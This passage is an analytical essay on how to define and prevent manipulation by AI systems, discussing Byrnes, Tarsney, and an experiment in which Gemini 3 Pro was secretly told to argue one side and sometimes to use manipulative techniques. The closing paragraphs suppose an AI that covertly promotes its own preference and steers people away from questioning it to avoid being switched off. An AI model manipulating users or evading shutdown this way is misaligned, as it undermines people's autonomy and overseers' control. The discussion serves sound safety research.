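### Does an explainer have to care what the listener thinks?

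Byrnes considers an AI that has no stake in what people end up wanting. He sees a lot of merit in the idea but rejects it. He thinks the most important job for advanced AI is to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. He doesn't think an AI of the kind he studies could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. He wants something like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and keeps thinking of ways to correct them.

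Giving the AI an extra point for a true answer is enough to make it tell the traveller that the road is closed. But the AI would also earn that point for correctly explaining a flawed reactor design, even if none of the engineers could follow the explanation. To do better, it has to check what they have understood and try again, so its score has to depend on their understanding. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* makes a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises. Such software has an incentive to change students' beliefs and would be useless if it didn't act on it.

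A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand its evidence and arguments fully, but not aim at what they conclude. If people understood an argument and dismissed it because of some bias, the AI wouldn't try to get around the bias. In the notation above, *K* could stand for what a person understands and *D* for what she decides, and the AI would choose its explanation by

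$$\max_a \; U(K_a, D_{\bar a}).$$

Suppose the traveller asks about the tunnel. The AI has a reason to explain the cost estimates again if she has misread them, but not if she has understood them and still wants the tunnel. In the icy road example, an assistant trying to reassure her would say that the road is icy but the snowplough has been through, and one trying to keep her at home would mention only the ice. An assistant trying only to help her understand the conditions would mention both the ice and the plough.

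This seems a good answer to Byrnes's objection as he states it. The AI can care a great deal about whether she follows the argument and still have no reason to prefer one decision. Understanding often settles the decision, though. If she understands that the barrier is down, she will take the train, and the AI can foresee this. But it gets no credit for her taking the train, so if the road were open, it would explain that just as carefully.

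Some difficulties remain. Byrnes notes that beliefs and desires are entangled, so an AI can't always aim at one without aiming at the other. Someone also has to decide what the traveller should understand. If the reward covers traffic forecasts but not the hospital that the valley could build instead, the AI will give her a slanted picture without aiming to. Armstrong's exam would have the same problem, because somebody has to write the questions. It can also be hard to tell whether a person has understood an argument and rejected it or has failed to understand it. A student who can recite the evidence for evolution but finds it unconvincing might be in either position.

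Another commenter observed that a sincere conspiracy theorist can behave exactly like Byrnes's nerd. The theorist wants you to understand, notices what confuses you and patiently works through it. A rule about the AI's aim therefore doesn't protect people from an AI that is honestly mistaken.

It is also hard to check an AI's aim. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes manipulation by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing people would raise its reward in training. It has intent if it behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective. A system can have the incentive without the intent, because training may never lead it to act on the incentive. If the definition left out intent, a system that hit on a harmful trick once while trying things at random would count as a manipulator.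 But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent. Several proposed tests require information about what the system expects to happen and what it is trying to achieve, which a language model doesn't store anywhere that is easy to read.

### Which methods are acceptable?

It may be easier to check what the AI says and does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion, by contrast, uses honest, rational arguments, and listeners authentically endorse their new beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions.

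Such a rule would clearly allow an AI to tell the traveller that the pass is closed and show her the webcam. Other cases are less clear, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the distinction contentious in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation. It adds that efforts to reduce manipulation could make AI systems less useful, for instance as educational tools, which is a milder form of the problem with the ban.

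Covertness, the third feature, seems the most promising place to draw the line. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* calls influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent, coercion if they know but don't assent, and manipulation if they don't know. But people can be unaware of many things about an AI, including how it was trained or even that it is there, and almost nobody who uses a chatbot could explain why it picked one sentence over another. It isn't clear which of these things people need to know for the influence not to be covert.

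Asking people whether they noticed the influence isn't a reliable test either, since they may be mistaken, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Requiring arguments isn't enough. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give smokers no new information, but they don't seem clearly manipulative. People can also manipulate with true facts, for example by telling you about recent plane crashes because they don't want you to board a flight.

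Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure an AI's methods of influence separately from their results in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they instead told it not to deceive people or make things up.

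Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Both versions changed views on policy more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions' effects.

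So a rule against these eight techniques might have removed most of the pressure from the policy conversations without making the model noticeably less persuasive. This fits the earlier finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that models told to concentrate on facts persuaded people better than models simply told to persuade them. But the model told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's views about investments and at reversing their preferences about supplements. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses such techniques doesn't consistently predict how well it changes minds.

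A list of forbidden techniques can also miss a hidden aim. In the experiment, the model that mostly avoided the eight techniques still had a secret side to argue for, and nothing on the list covers that. Akbulut and colleagues do say that rational persuasion requires transparent goals. A rule about methods would therefore need to make the AI disclose what it was trying to achieve, which leads back to the question of its aim. A list can also forbid good behaviour. If the assistant warns the traveller that people have frozen to death on the pass, it is appealing to fear, but the warning may be what she needs to hear.

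Existing rules mix these approaches. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. So it sets conditions on both methods and results. Akbulut and colleagues measure both, partly because developers can observe a model's methods before release much more reliably than the harm it will do. OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines, which warn against steering users with an agenda, are closer to a rule about aims.

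Older areas of law also differ on whether intent matters. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reports that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States but not in Britain. Most American law on deceptive trading doesn't require intent, though courts treat proof of it as important evidence. None of these rules forbids changing what people believe. A seller may tell customers that a car is safe, but regulators intervene when the claim is deceptive.

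### Would the person endorse the result?

A third approach is to judge influence by where it leaves people, by their own standards. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A statement is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal if she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity, such as public records, and has had enough time to think it over.

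These conditions are deliberately modest and don't require the better-informed traveller to reason well or draw the right conclusions from what she reads. Researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they said. The better-informed traveller also has to judge what would suit the real one. She wouldn't check the webcam herself, since she already knows what it shows, but she might well advise the real traveller to check it.

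Suppose the road is open and the road agency has posted today's conditions online. The gloomy hint that lowers the traveller's probability from 0.8 to 0.73 is then both deceptive and manipulative, since it moves her away from what she would learn from the agency's page and leads her to take the train. Tarsney's definition also works for Krueger's slot machines, which were a problem for the truth-only rule. If anyone can look up what both machines pay, then under semi-ideal conditions the player would regard her switch to the worse one as a mistake. Showing her results from only one machine was therefore manipulative, even though the results were all genuine.

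Tarsney uses the listener's own verdict because he doesn't want AI systems to be paternalistic. An AI that aimed to give people rational beliefs might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that they would correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. One that aimed to do people good might exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise. His standard would count both as misleading if the people concerned would object once they had the facts. It can also cover contested questions such as the tunnel, because it depends on what the particular person would conclude and doesn't require a correct answer.

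It is much less strict about methods. Suppose the pass is closed and the assistant tells the traveller true and terrifying stories about drivers trapped in the snow until she takes the train. She would endorse taking the train, so the stories don't count as manipulative about that choice. Tarsney seems to accept this. He points out that an AI might "bypass" people's deliberation by being so trustworthy that they believe it at once, as the traveller does when she hears "closed" and turns back. He also thinks manipulation doesn't have to be covert, because advertisements can manipulate people who know the ads are trying to influence them.

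The definition has a more serious problem with new information. Suppose the assistant has just seen the barrier come down, but the agency's page still lists the road as open. Under semi-ideal conditions, the traveller would read that page and conclude that the road was open. Taken literally, the definition makes it deceptive to tell her truthfully that the road is closed, because that answer moves her away from her conclusion. A designer could fix this by adding the AI's own evidence to the information she is assumed to have. But then she would have to judge that evidence, and a person might need the AI's help to understand the evidence for the discoveries that Byrnes wants AI to explain.

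Testing a model directly would also be laborious, because evaluators would have to compare what people believed at first, what they believed after talking to the model, and what they endorsed after a proper investigation. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work per model, and developers can easily produce many variants of each. He would therefore train separate AI systems to spot misleading statements and add context, perhaps by rewarding them when people's views after reading the context match the views people reach after sustained inquiry. He would also require AI-written text to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the full original output.

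Byrnes's doubts about infinite reflection apply less strongly here, because Tarsney asks only for enough time. But reflection may still have no single result, because someone has to choose what to read first about a tunnel, and the order may affect the verdict. If AI systems come to write much of the public record, they will also shape the conditions under which people are supposed to detect their influence.

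Byrnes adds that people should judge an influence before they undergo it, because a brainwashed person will be glad of the brainwashing. One commenter offered a way to do this, based on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. If you trust the process that will form your later opinion, then learning what that opinion will be should lead you to adopt it now. In symbols,

$$P(H \mid \text{my later probability for } H \text{ is } r) = r.$$

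People don't trust every such process. You wouldn't defer to the opinions you will have when drunk, and many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more. The commenter calls a change of mind legitimate if it respects this principle, and suggests training a fast, capable AI to predict where a slow and trusted process of reflection would lead. An advantage of the test is that it uses the person's judgment before anyone has tampered with it, but that judgment can be wrong. If the traveller trusts an assistant that lies, she will defer in advance to whatever it will make her think. The commenter accepts that what makes a change legitimate is still an open question, and expects the answer to be as complicated as human values.

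### Is manipulation a confused idea?

Byrnes suspects that all these attempts run into trouble because the ordinary idea of manipulation rests on a mistake about free will. In his example, Bob lies to someone about what a button does, and they press it. We feel that Bob's will caused the press and that the other person was only his instrument. According to Byrnes, this treats a will as something that causes actions but has no causes itself. But everyone's wants have causes, including upbringing, hunger and what other people said, so no action starts from a will that nothing influenced.

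He also thinks the words express approval or disapproval. We call influence counsel or inspiration when it seems good and manipulation when it seems bad. This worries him because people who learn to influence others skilfully tend to see their own influence as good. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulating people, but also wanted a particular future, might gradually shift people's norms toward that future and regard this as helpful advice.

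Byrnes worries that the idea of manipulation might do little to restrain an AI that understood people very well. The idea belongs to an inaccurate model of people, and the AI would plan with its accurate one. He compares this to the way the moon seems to follow you as you walk at night. That confused impression is harmless to a NASA engineer, who can share it and still plot correct routes to the moon because she plots them with physics.

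Several commenters thought he had given up too much. One described deception without mentioning free will: one party tells another falsehoods or partial truths, which predictably give the second party false beliefs, and the second party then acts in a way that serves the first. This fits the example of Bob and the button. Byrnes replied that particular examples may not invoke free will explicitly, but that a lifetime of thinking in those terms still influences how we think about deception. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the definition fails. However, the definition covers only false beliefs, so it doesn't apply to an AI that changes what someone wants.

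The path-specific objective doesn't depend on free will either. It needs a causal diagram and a default action, and it works the same way if the person's decisions have causes. Byrnes's separate objection was that an AI that doesn't care what people conclude would explain things badly.

Another commenter argued that a sound idea of non-manipulation must exist, because any general intelligence would need one internally. Intelligent systems split problems into smaller ones, and if the part working on one small problem could take over the others, the whole system would keep losing track of its goals. Byrnes pictured someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater. The part of the mind handling drying could use the hottest setting, which would shrink the sweater, and then delete the goal of looking nice. He replied that human minds don't have such separate parts,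 and that people keep the larger goal in the background while they work on the smaller one. The commenter answered that people do get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. The commenter admitted that the argument doesn't specify what the sound idea is, so designers can't yet do much with it.

A more practical reply was that people can draw the line themselves. You could tell an AI not to influence you in ways you would call manipulative, and to report borderline cases. It might then admit that it likes pink ponies and has been describing futures so that ponies sound wonderful, and you could tell it to stop. Someone else answered that they would switch such an AI off. An AI that wanted ponies would therefore have a reason to steer people away from asking, or to arrange for somebody more easygoing to ask. The first commenter thought an AI wouldn't do this if it cared more about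 following instructions than about ponies. So the proposal lets people decide what counts as manipulation, but it still needs designers to build an AI that doesn't want to influence that decision.
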